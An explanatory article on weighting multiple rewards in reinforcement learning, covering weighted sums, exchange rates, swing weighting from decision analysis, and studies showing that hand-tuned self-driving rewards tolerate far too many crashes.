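# Setting trade-offs between rewards by hand or learning them

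## Several rewards, one decision: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number (the reward), and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Most tasks have more than one thing worth scoring. A delivery vehicle should be fast and burn little fuel; a chatbot should be correct, brief and harmless. When these aims conflict, training needs a rule for how much of one to give up for another. The usual rule multiplies each reward by a weight and adds up the results. Engineers mostly choose the weights by hand, though much research is now on learning them, or on learning something related that is also called a weight.

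### States, actions and returns

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the subject with the example of a reservoir that has a power station at its dam. The state is the situation at a given moment, such as the level of the lake and the season. The action is how far to open the gates. A policy is the rule by which the trained system chooses its actions, and training changes that rule. In the basic cycle that most methods share, described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the system observes the state, acts, and then observes the next state and a reward. After many steps, the learning algorithm has a record of which states and rewards tend to follow which actions, and it adjusts the policy accordingly.

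The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Training aims for a high return, which can require a low reward now. For example, releasing water in spring earns money from electricity immediately but leaves too little for the fields in summer. Many methods also discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. Discounting changes the totals but not the reasoning about weights.

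Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the question plus the text written so far, the action is the next word or fragment of a word, and the reward often comes only when the answer is complete.

### The reward vector and the weighted sum

Standard reinforcement learning uses a single reward number at each step. The designer of the reservoir controller would therefore assign a large penalty to a flood, a positive reward to power output and a negative reward to every step in which farmers run short of water. Hayes and colleagues describe how the designer then trains the system, observes its behaviour, and changes the numbers until that behaviour is acceptable.

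The alternative is to keep the signals apart. Each step then yields a reward vector, here one number for power, one for irrigation and one for flooding, and the return becomes a list of three totals. Such lists do not put policies in order. If one policy produces more power and another waters more fields, neither is better until somebody says how power compares with water. Any rule that turns a reward vector, or a vector of returns, into one number is a scalarization. The weighted sum is the common one:

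r = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wn·rn

Here r1 to rn are the separate rewards and w1 to wn are their weights, which form the weight vector. By convention, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) defines them this way for language models. Requiring them to sum to 1 doesn't affect how options are ranked, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number scales the scores without changing their order.

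Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, call the weighted sum the dominant practical workaround for the fact that, in general, no single policy maximises every reward at once. They criticise the method, so their statement that it is popular carries some weight. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, also describe it as common practice in training language models, where the rewards may cover correctness, format, length and the number of bugs in a program.

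A plain sum of rewards is a weighted sum with equal weights. To train a model to reason, the Chinese company DeepSeek added a reward for a correct final answer to an equally weighted reward for the required format (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A later version also had a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, because the earlier one had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. This addition slightly lowered the model's performance, but the developers kept it because people found the results easier to read. Weights express this kind of trade-off. *OmniSapiens* (2026), which describes a model for interpreting social behaviour, weights the task reward at 0.8, the format reward at 0.2 and a penalty for excessive length at 0.75. These are hand-set weights, which a person fixes before training.

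Much of the appeal of the weighted sum is that it gives the same result whether the weights are applied at each step or to the totals. Suppose an episode lasts two steps, with reward vectors (3, 1) and (4, 5), and each objective has weight 0.5. Weighting at each step gives 2 and then 4.5, for a total of 6.5. Adding the vectors first gives (7, 6), and weighting that also gives 6.5. An ordinary single-reward algorithm can therefore work on the weighted rewards step by step and still maximise the weighted return. Most other scalarizations lack this property. A rule that takes the smaller of the two numbers, for example, gives 1 + 4 = 5 when applied at each step and 6 when applied to the totals.

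### Four policies and two thresholds

Suppose a task has two objectives and only four possible policies. Policy A has returns of (10, 0), B has (0, 10), C has (8, 3) and D has (7, 6). Let w be the weight on the first objective and 1 − w the weight on the second.

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. All four policies lie on it because any policy that beats another on one objective does worse than it on the other. From best to worst, they rank A, C, D, B on the first objective and B, D, C, A on the second.

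The front therefore eliminates nothing here, and the weights have to decide. The four scores are:

- A: 10w
- B: 10(1 − w) = 10 − 10w
- C: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w
- D: 7w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + w

Each score is a straight line in w, and the highest line at a given weight wins. B wins at w = 0. As w increases, B's score falls and D's slowly rises. They are equal when 10 − 10w = 6 + w, so w = 4/11, or about 0.36. D then has the highest score until w = 2/3, where it equals A's score (10w = 6 + w). A wins above 2/3, and C does not win at any weight.

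| w | A (10, 0) | B (0, 10) | C (8, 3) | D (7, 6) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 6.20 | B |
| 0.35 | 3.50 | 6.50 | 4.75 | 6.35 | B |
| 0.37 | 3.70 | 6.30 | 4.85 | 6.37 | D |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 6.50 | D |
| 0.65 | 6.50 | 3.50 | 6.25 | 6.65 | D |
| 0.70 | 7.00 | 3.00 | 6.50 | 6.70 | A |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 7.50 | 6.90 | A |

As the weight w changes, the behaviour jumps at the thresholds and is constant between them. Moving w from 0.35 to 0.37 raises the return on the first objective from 0 to 7 and lowers the return on the second by 4, while moving it from 0.37 to 0.65 leaves both returns unchanged. The winning score does not jump at the threshold, because B and D tie at about 6.36 when w = 4/11. An engineer who tracked only that score could therefore miss the change in behaviour.

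Real tasks usually allow far more than four policies, so the jumps may be small enough to look gradual. The calculation also assumes that training finds the highest-scoring policy, which is not guaranteed.

### When the weights become known

Some researchers doubt that several rewards need any special treatment. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be well described as maximising the expected total of one number. If so, every problem with a reward vector should convert into one with a single reward. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) respond by asking when the conversion can happen. They distinguish three situations according to when the weights become known and whether anyone ever states them.

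Sometimes the weights are known before training. Combining the rewards with a weighted sum is then easy, for the reason the two-step episode illustrated, and standard algorithms can solve the resulting single-reward problem. If someone is sure that w = 0.5, training only needs to find D. Roijers and colleagues still list this situation among the motives for special methods, because other scalarizations can leave a single-reward problem that standard algorithms cannot handle.

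In other cases the weights are known only at the moment of use. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that has to limit both travel times and pollution. Economists can put a price on commuters' lost time, and the operator pays for pollution with credits bought on an open market. Both objectives can therefore be converted into money, but the price of credits changes daily, and replanning a complex network each day may be too slow. It can then be better to compute in advance a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every price, and to look up the right one each morning. For the four-policy task, that set is A, B and D. Preparing the set takes more computation than training one policy, but the operator does it only once.

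In the remaining situation, nobody can state the weights, so a person chooses from a set of finished policies. Roijers and colleagues add to their transport example a new railway line that would speed up journeys but spoil a beautiful view. A planner may be unable to say how many minutes the view is worth, and a committee may never agree on a figure. The fall in nearby house prices could provide an estimate, but Roijers and colleagues argue that setting weights in advance means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which people find much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Someone who sees the four pairs of returns can choose one directly, and may choose C.

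Commercial language models already offer something close to this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with three modes of reasoning effort, each trained with its own length penalty. A user who tries the modes and picks one has chosen a trade-off between thoroughness and brevity without putting a number on either.

Hayes and colleagues later added three more situations, mainly to allow for people who are unsure of their preferences or change them. As an example of changing preferences, they give military procurement, where a plan may run for fifteen years under successive governments with different priorities. In another of these situations, the system asks the user to rank possible solutions during training, so that it learns the task and the user's preferences at the same time.

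### Three meanings of "learning the trade-off"

That last case shows how easy it is to confuse two kinds of learning. The literature describes three kinds, which all involve weights and training but address different questions and need different evidence.

One question is how to act well under whatever weights somebody supplies. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a navigation system that weighs a commute's length, price and environmental impact. A user who cares about time on Monday and money on Tuesday would have to retrain an ordinary system. Friedman and Fontaine instead train a single weight-conditioned policy, which takes the weight vector as an input. In the four-policy task, a perfect weight-conditioned policy would behave like B at w = 0.2, like D at 0.5 and like A at 0.9, but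 it would not have learned which of those weights anybody wants.

Finding out which weights people want is a separate problem that requires evidence from people. If someone picks D from the four, and a weighted sum describes that person's preferences, then w lies between 4/11 and 2/3, but the choice doesn't narrow it any further. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, built by Harland and colleagues, that keeps revising such an estimate. It learns a set of policies, runs one of them and monitors the user's reaction after every action. If the user seems displeased, it apologizes, updates its model of the user's preferences and switches to a policy that fits the new model. The system has to learn both policies and preferences, and either can fail independently. It might estimate the user's wishes correctly but have no good policy to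 match them, or have excellent policies but pick the wrong one.

The third question is which weights would make learning go better at the current point in training. Adaptive weighting changes the weights automatically, based on training statistics. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The correctness reward levelled off after about 25 to 30 training steps, while the format reward was still low and had most of its rise to come. Their rule shifts weight towards the reward that varies more across a batch of answers, relative to its average. They reasoned that the model has little left to learn from a reward when all answers score alike on it. The extra weight on format therefore does not reflect how much anyone values format.

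He and colleagues keep the two matters apart in their notation. A person can set priority weights, and the method multiplies these by its own. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), another proposal for reweighting during training, also starts from weights it calls prescribed. However, the product of the two sets drives each update, so the method's weights can change the trade-off that the person set. Suppose a person gives both objectives in the four-policy task a weight of 0.5, which should lead to D, and an adaptive rule gives the first objective three times the weight of the second. The combined weights are then in the ratio of 0.75 to 0.25, and at w = 0.75 the winner is A. A brief imbalance may do no harm and may speed up learning, but if it lasted until the end of training, the system would have followed a trade-off that nobody chose.

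Papers use the word "dynamic" in different senses. Roijers and colleagues call weights "dynamic" when they change during use for outside reasons, as the price of pollution credits does, whereas He and colleagues use "dynamic weighting" for their automatic rule. A paper about learning or adapting the weights could therefore address any of the three problems. The quickest way to tell which is to check whether its weights come from a user's input, evidence of people's preferences, or the statistics of the training run.

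## What the weights say, and how to set them by hand

A hand-set weight such as 0.5 is hard to judge on its own, so it helps to convert it into an exchange rate, which is the amount of one objective that makes up for losing one unit of another.

At w = 2/3, the score is two-thirds of the first return plus one-third of the second. Gaining one unit of the first objective adds 2/3 to the score, and losing two units of the second subtracts 2/3, so one unit of the first is worth two of the second. For any w below 1, one unit of the first is worth w/(1 − w) units of the second, which is 1 at w = 0.5, 4 at w = 0.8 and 9 at w = 0.9. Raising w by just 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.9, more than doubles this rate.

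The thresholds in the four-policy task are exchange rates too. Moving from D (7, 6) to A (10, 0) gains 3 units of the first objective and loses 6 of the second, or 2 for each unit gained. A is therefore best only when the weight on the first objective is more than twice the weight on the second. Moving from B to D gains 7 units and loses 4, or 4/7 for each unit gained, so the threshold is where w/(1 − w) equals 4/7, at w = 4/11.

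Decision analysis, the study of how to help people choose between options when their aims conflict, calls such a rate a value trade-off. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002), Ralph Keeney, one of the field's founders, defines it as how much one must gain on one objective to compensate for doing less well on another, which relates two amounts and does not mention importance.

### Why importance is not enough

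Suppose the second objective is a length in centimetres and someone switches to millimetres. Every return on that objective grows tenfold, so B becomes (0, 100) and D becomes (7, 60). The same weights now select a different policy.

| Policy | Returns in cm | Score at w = 0.5 | Returns in mm | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 10/11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 5.0 | (10, 0) | 5.0 | 9.1 |
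| B | (0, 10) | 5.0 | (0, 100) | 50.0 | 9.1 |
| C | (8, 3) | 5.5 | (8, 30) | 19.0 | 10.0 |
| D | (7, 6) | 6.5 | (7, 60) | 33.5 | 11.8 |

B now wins instead of D, although nobody's preferences have changed. With equal weights, a unit of the first objective used to be worth a centimetre and is now worth a millimetre. Restoring the old trade-off takes a weight ratio of 10 to 1, or w = 10/11. Saying only that the two objectives are equally important doesn't determine which of these weights to use.

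The same caution applies to published weights. *OmniSapiens* gives the length penalty almost as large a weight as the task reward, but the weights alone don't make brevity almost as important as the task. Its importance also depends on how much the penalty can vary compared with the task reward, and on whether the training method rescales the rewards, which a later section covers.

The range of an objective, the gap between its worst and best levels, matters for a similar reason. The British government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of buying a family car. If all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety can hardly affect the choice, so under the guidance it should get a much lower weight than other factors, even though most buyers would call it highly important.

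This advice applies to weights that multiply scores. Analysts often rescale each objective so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 100, so in the car example the whole safety scale covers a tiny difference. Weights on raw units are different, because the value of preventing one injury doesn't depend on which cars are on the list. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, give an example in which a new option widens the gap between the lowest and highest cost from €100,000 to €500,000. One point on the cost scale then stands for €5,000 instead of €1,000, so the weight on cost should become five times as large relative to the others.

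People adjust their weights too little for the range. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, reports two experiments in which direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. Weights from questions about swings and trade-offs did change, but less than they should have. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also found too little adjustment with both methods it tested. Labels can affect weights too. Marttunen and colleagues mention some evidence that environmental and social objectives get higher weights than economic ones, possibly because people see them as morally more important.

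### Listing outcomes and removing hints

In a sound procedure, the designer therefore sets the weights last. The designer lists the outcomes that matter, removes any that are only a means to another, fixes units and ranges, asks how much of one outcome is worth giving up for more of another, and calculates the weights from the answers.

A complete list is hard to write. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney describes research in which people typically named only half of the values relevant to a decision that was important to them. The values they missed mattered to them about as much as the ones they named. He advises people to write a wish list, double its length, and then look for more by asking what is good or bad about particular options, real or invented. For groups, he recommends that each person first make a list alone, because people otherwise anchor on one another's ideas. Bond, Carlson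 and Keeney (2008) cite research showing that companies also often consider too few criteria in strategic decisions.

In a weighted sum, leaving an outcome out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Without the second objective, A would score highest in the four-policy task, and a policy with returns of (10.1, −1000) would score higher than A. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a self-driving car whose reward covers progress towards the destination but not the passengers' experience. The reward doesn't penalise harsh acceleration, so the car may learn to drive that way.

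Official measures can be just as narrow. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, which occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode or a safety driver takes control. This measure covers only distance and one kind of undesirable event. Knox and colleagues list eight things a driving reward may need to cover, including fuel, wear on the vehicle, obeying the law and effects on people outside the car.

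The next step is to remove objectives that matter only because they help to achieve something else. Keeney calls these means objectives, and calls those that matter in themselves fundamental objectives. For an oil pipeline, following safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents. Accidents matter because of deaths, environmental damage and cost. Scoring both the procedures and the deaths would count the same benefit twice.

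Reinforcement learning researchers often add rewards for the means to a goal to speed up training, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications on self-driving cars that they reviewed. Some rewards favoured staying near the centre of the lane, and others favoured overtaking or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

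A reward term that is only a hint about how to behave, such as a penalty for changing lanes, has no correct weight against the things people care about. Fuel and safety both matter, so giving up a little of one for enough of the other can be an improvement, but giving up safety to change lanes less often gains nothing that anybody wanted. Some forms of shaping, the practice of adding such hints, provably leave the best policies unchanged. Knox and colleagues recommend using those forms and specifying them separately from the true reward.

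Proxies, which are indirect measures of an outcome, are harder to classify because sometimes nothing better is available. They are also easy to overweight. Marttunen and colleagues cite an experiment on pollution control in which people gave too much weight to emissions relative to illness, the outcome that mattered.

### When an outcome counts twice

Genuine outcomes can overlap too. Knox and colleagues consider a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, which counts damage to the car in a collision twice. Dropping either penalty would leave something out, since collisions also hurt people and ordinary wear also leads to repairs. They suggest dividing the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to external objects, and damage to the car, then dropping the last part because the repair costs already include it.

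An overlap between terms can change the result in the four-policy task. Suppose the first objective enters the sum twice, under two names, and all three terms have the same weight. The first objective then counts double, so w is in effect 2/3, and A ties with D. The designer meant to set w = 0.5, which would have made D clearly the best policy.

People also tend to give an outcome more weight when a list breaks it into parts. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the average weight a large group gives an objective tends towards 1/n, where n is the number of objectives. Safety would get about half the weight in a list of only safety and cost, but about three-quarters in total if the list split it into injuries to passengers, injuries to pedestrians and damage to property.

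Marttunen and colleagues found five experiments on splitting objectives, and splitting changed the weights in all five. The effect has appeared even when participants were told to avoid it. Most earlier experiments on such biases used students and hypothetical decisions, so Marttunen and colleagues also analysed 61 real environmental and energy cases. Their results suggest that the structure of the list of objectives can substantially influence the weights in real cases too.

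### Scales, swings and indifference

Each outcome on the finished list needs a unit and a range, and a convenient unit can be the wrong one. Knox and colleagues point out that if you measure a taxi's progress by the fraction of the route it completes, a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. They would much rather use the second taxi.

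A weighted sum also treats every additional unit of a measure as equally valuable. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, describes a fictional crisis-response centre where this is false. Raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The solution is to convert calls into points with a curve and apply the weight to the points.

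A weighted sum also requires that the exchange rate between two outcomes not depend on the level of a third. When people answer "it depends" to a question about two outcomes, their exchange rate may depend on a third. In that case, revising the list of outcomes is usually easier than abandoning the weighted sum.

Swing weighting, the method in both British guides, then asks people to compare whole ranges. In the four-policy task, both objectives run from 0 to 10 in the original units. The analyst describes an imaginary policy with returns of (0, 0) and asks which objective the person would rather raise to 10. If the person chooses the first, that swing gets 100 points, and the person rates the other against it. If the second gets 60 points, the weights are 100/160 = 0.625 and 60/160 = 0.375. Since the first weight lies between 4/11 and 2/3, D wins.

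Switching to millimetres no longer changes the result. The second objective now runs from 0 to 100, but the swing is the same physical change and should still get 60 points. The analyst divides each swing weight by its range to get weights for the raw returns, which gives 0.625/10 = 0.0625 and 0.375/100 = 0.00375. Scaled to sum to 1, these are about 0.943 and 0.057, and D wins again.

It can be hard to say why a swing deserves 60 points instead of 50. The trade-off procedure, which Keeney and Howard Raiffa published in 1976, avoids ratings by finding a point of indifference. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes the steps. The person ranks the swings and then compares two imaginary options. In the four-policy task, the options would be (0, 10) and (x, 0), and the person adjusts x until the two seem equally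 good. If that happens at x = 6, then 6w = 10(1 − w), so w is again 0.625. With n objectives, the person compares the top-ranked one with each of the others, which gives n − 1 equations. The last equation is that the weights sum to 1.

The starting point of the question can affect the answer. Sun and colleagues expected people who adjust x upwards from its worst level to stop too soon, which would make the top-ranked objective look more valuable than it is. Someone whose true answer was 6 but who stopped at 4.5 would get w = 0.69, and A would win instead of D. In a study of 336 people judging apartments, they found that this kind of anchoring had a significant effect on the weights. They reduced the effect with a longer procedure that also compares every objective with the lowest-ranked one, then finds the weights that best fit both sets of answers.

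Recalculating the result with slightly different weights shows whether small errors in the weights matter. The worked example in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* has four criteria with weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, and Option A beats Option C by 85 points to 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent, C leads by 83 to 82.5. An analyst who found this would need to ask more carefully about the weight of the second criterion, on which C scores best.

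### Putting a price on everything

Prices can also serve as the exchange rates between rewards. If every outcome has a price, the rewards can be added without further weights. Knox and colleagues propose this for self-driving cars, where the reward would be the expected change in net profit for everyone the journey affects, including people outside the car.

Some outcomes can be converted directly into dollars. Government agencies already use a value of statistical life to compare costs with risks of death, and the US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million in 2020. This figure is the value of small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person's life. At that value, cutting one person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 would be worth $116.

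Keeney gives an example of a question that requires such a price. Is it worth $30 million to reduce the yearly chance that an offshore platform fails from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000? If the platform operates for 30 years, the reduction prevents 0.03 failures on average, so someone who answers yes values avoiding one failure at $1 billion or more. Working out this figure is a useful check, since a person may be comfortable with the $30 million but not with the $1 billion.

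Other outcomes are harder to price. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert these into one another. Where no market price exists, analysts can ask people what they would pay. But the answers depend partly on what people can afford, which is one reason different groups may disagree about the weights. Pricing can also bring back double counting. The Government Analysis Function warns against pricing a benefit in the cost analysis and then weighting it again among the unpriced benefits.

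### Values that may have no exchange rate

All of these methods assume that an exchange rate exists, which many philosophers doubt. Two values are often called incommensurable if no amount of one can make up for a loss of the other, as some people believe about freedom and security. It is a separate claim that two options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

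A well-known argument supports the claim that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. A planner might be unable to say whether building the railway line, which would shorten journeys but spoil a view, is better or worse than keeping the view. If the two options were equal, a line that saved one more second per journey would clearly be better than keeping the view. But the planner may find that decision just as hard, which suggests that the original options were not equal. A weighted sum cannot represent this situation, because it makes one option better unless the scores are equal, and then the smallest gain breaks the tie.

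Decision theorists usually reply that people trade such values against each other anyway. The planner has to either build the line or not. Roijers and colleagues argue that a user who selects a policy always scalarizes, even if only implicitly. Keeney calls the issues that value trade-offs address "difficult but unavoidable", since it is always possible to pay more to make something safer. People who insist that no sum could compensate for a death still risk a fatal crash by driving to the shops, and may stay at home only when the weather is bad enough. Knox and colleagues use this kind of limit to test driving rewards, as the next section describes.

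However, we can infer less from a choice than this reply suggests. Building the line shows at most that the planner valued the time saved at least as much as the view, which bounds the exchange rate but doesn't identify it. Some choices don't fit any constant rate. Someone who prefers C (8, 3) to D (7, 6) gives up 3 units of the second objective for 1 of the first, and so values a unit of the first at 3 or more units of the second. If they also prefer C to A (10, 0), they give up 2 units of the first for 3 of the second, and so value a unit of the first at 1.5 or less. No weighted sum fits both preferences, but a person who likes C best is not obviously making a mistake.

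People may not have a preference before they are asked about it. Sun and colleagues cite research showing that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that the context affects the result. If so, careful elicitation partly helps people work out what they want, but asking carelessly may determine which preferences they form.

A system trained on a weighted sum of rewards acts on some exchange rate between them, whether or not anybody thought about it. A designer who refuses to put a number on an outcome, and leaves it out of the reward, has given it a weight of zero. If someone would not give up an outcome in exchange for anything, a constraint that every acceptable policy must satisfy expresses this better than a very large weight.

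The objection is right that the people who supply the weights may not have values as precise as a figure like 0.625 suggests, so it is often better to ask them for a range. Even a wide range can be enough to settle the choice. If someone can say only that a unit of the first objective is worth between 0.6 and 1.9 units of the second, the weight on the first objective lies between 0.375 and about 0.655, and D wins throughout that range.

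## Testing hand-set weights, and how they have failed

Before training anything, a designer can check a set of weights by imagining a few complete episodes, adding up the reward each would earn, and seeing whether the totals agree with what people want. Knox and colleagues developed two tests of this kind and ran them on published rewards for self-driving cars. Most of the rewards failed the easier test, and the rest failed the harder one badly.

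### A crash against a parked car

In the easier test, the designer picks two episodes that nearly everyone would rank the same way, then checks that the better one has the higher return. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. The parked car should have the higher return, because nobody would send out a car that was certain to crash.

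They closely studied 10 of the 19 driving papers in their review. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode, so they got the missing details by writing to the papers' authors. They could test only nine of the rewards, because a collision appears to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

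One of the seven rewards comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress, subtracts 2 points for leaving the lane completely, and subtracts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, on the damage scale that Knox and colleagues report. The penalty for total damage therefore equals the reward for 0.02 mm of progress. On a 1 km route, the car that crashes halfway scores about 501 points and the parked car scores 0. Another reward gives up to 5 points for every tenth of a second of driving and subtracts 10 for a collision, so two-tenths of a second of driving can offset a collision.

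A car trained on the CARLA reward would still have a reason to avoid crashing. A completed trip earns 1,003 points, and a crash ends the trip, so crashing halfway loses about half of them. The mistake is in how the reward compares driving with not driving at all, which matters when a car isn't good enough to be on the road. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

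### How many crashes a reward allows

Passing the ranking test shows only that a certain crash is worse than staying parked. It doesn't show how much risk of a crash the reward accepts. To find that out, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point, the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

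Suppose an episode's return is 0 if the car stays parked, 10 if it completes a 10 km trip, and −100 if it crashes halfway. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and staying parked have the same expected return when 10p − 100(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 10/11. At that rate the car crashes on average once every 11 trips, or once every 105 km, because it drives ten full trips and half of another for each crash. Any policy that crashes less often scores better than staying parked.

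Few people would accept that crash rate, even though a penalty of −100 looks severe next to a reward of 10. Suppose a regulator wanted at least 500,000 km per collision. That is 49,999.5 successful trips for each crash, so the crash would need a return of −499,995.

| Return for a crash | Successful trips per crash | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 10 | 105 km |
| −1,000 | 100 | 1,005 km |
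| −10,000 | 1,000 | 10,005 km |
| −499,995 | 49,999.5 | 500,000 km |

The return for staying parked matters too. Designers often subtract a little reward at every step to discourage delay, and a parked car incurs that penalty until time runs out. If staying parked earned −50 in this example, the indifference point would fall to p = 5/11, or about 13 km per collision. With the crash penalty unchanged, driving could cause about eight times as many crashes per kilometre and still match the return for staying parked.

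Knox and colleagues applied this test to the two rewards that had ranked the parked car above the crash. Driving scored the same as staying parked at one collision per 0.11 km under one reward and one per 1.02 km under the other. The stricter reward comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It gives a successful trip about −31, a parked car −120 and a crash about −2,342. (The appendix prints −516 for the crash, but the reward formula gives −2,342, and only that value produces the published result.) A successful trip therefore scores 89 points more than staying parked and a crash about 2,222 fewer, so it takes 25 successes to offset one crash. Each trip is 40 m long, so that comes to about 1 km.

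For comparison, they estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash by multiplying that age group's usual crash rate by 37, which gives roughly one collision per 2,000 km. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as these teenagers and still score as well as a parked car. The −100 penalty in the worked example is also too small, by a factor of about 20.

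These figures are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths for several papers. Short routes also lower the distance per collision, but they can't explain the whole gap. If the LeTS-Drive returns applied to a 10 km trip, the break-even point would still be only about 256 km per collision.

### When a large penalty stops the car

Knox and colleagues give a practical argument for small crash penalties, which counts against their own test. An untrained car crashes constantly. If the penalty for a crash is very large, the learning algorithm may settle on never moving, which is the better choice while the car drives so badly. The car then gets no more practice and never improves.

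In the worked example, a beginner that crashes on half its trips would average about −250,000 per trip with the penalty of 499,995, compared with 0 for staying parked. Driving would be worthwhile for it only if the penalty were below 10.

Knox and colleagues reply that people want the same things from a car however well it drives, whereas the penalty that keeps a beginner moving depends on its skill and would have to rise as it improves. They suggest setting the true penalty at the level people want, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it gradually to the true value. Because the smaller penalty is temporary, the finished system is judged by the intended trade-off. Training could also start from a policy that already drives fairly well.

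This answers the objection in principle, because a penalty being useful on the first day of training doesn't justify keeping the same penalty at the end. However, Knox and colleagues had not tried the method, and they list a demonstration as future work.

### Tuning by trial and error

The weights in these papers mostly came from trial and error. Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had started with a weighted sum and adjusted it until the trained system behaved acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

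Watching a trained system catches some mistakes, such as a reward for progress that a car can collect repeatedly by driving in circles. Knox and colleagues found no loophole this obvious in the driving papers, perhaps because tuning had already removed any. For less obvious loopholes, they suggest taking an episode that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original episode has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

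They also accept changing a reward after a system behaves badly, if the behaviour shows the designer that the reward measures the wrong thing. They object to changing the definition of the task because a particular algorithm has trouble learning it. The weights may then suit that algorithm and the amount of training used during tuning, but work badly with anything else.

Booth and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent moves around the grid for 200 steps, and its aim is to spend as many of them as possible without being hungry. It can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

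Researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how much time the agents spent without hunger during training. They then lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward led to about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 but about 13,000 at 0.99. Switching between learning algorithms also changed the rankings, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

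Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and tried about four rewards each. The researchers report that 68% overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings, and that 53% submitted a reward that did not encode the task.

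The 68% is 15 of 22 people, which leaves out anyone who tried only one reward or whose final reward failed even in easy layouts. Booth and colleagues also defined overfitting fairly loosely. They trained three standard algorithms on every reward a participant had tried, and counted the participant as overfitting if a rejected reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. Some of the gaps were very large. With one algorithm, a reward that one participant rejected led to 138,092 steps without hunger, while the reward they submitted led to 1,031.

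The 53% is more worrying because it doesn't depend on how well any algorithm learns. Booth and colleagues calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward and checked whether it was also best for the actual task. 83% of the rewards passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. A designer who had watched an agent succeed in an easy layout might not have known that the reward was wrong.

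### Rewards add up

Many of the invalid rewards came from the mistake of setting each number by how good the situation was, which 83% of the study's participants did. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, because it was the best situation, and −1 to being both, because it was the worst. The same participant gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty.

The algorithm maximises the total reward over the whole episode, so the best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers are sensible as ratings of single moments.

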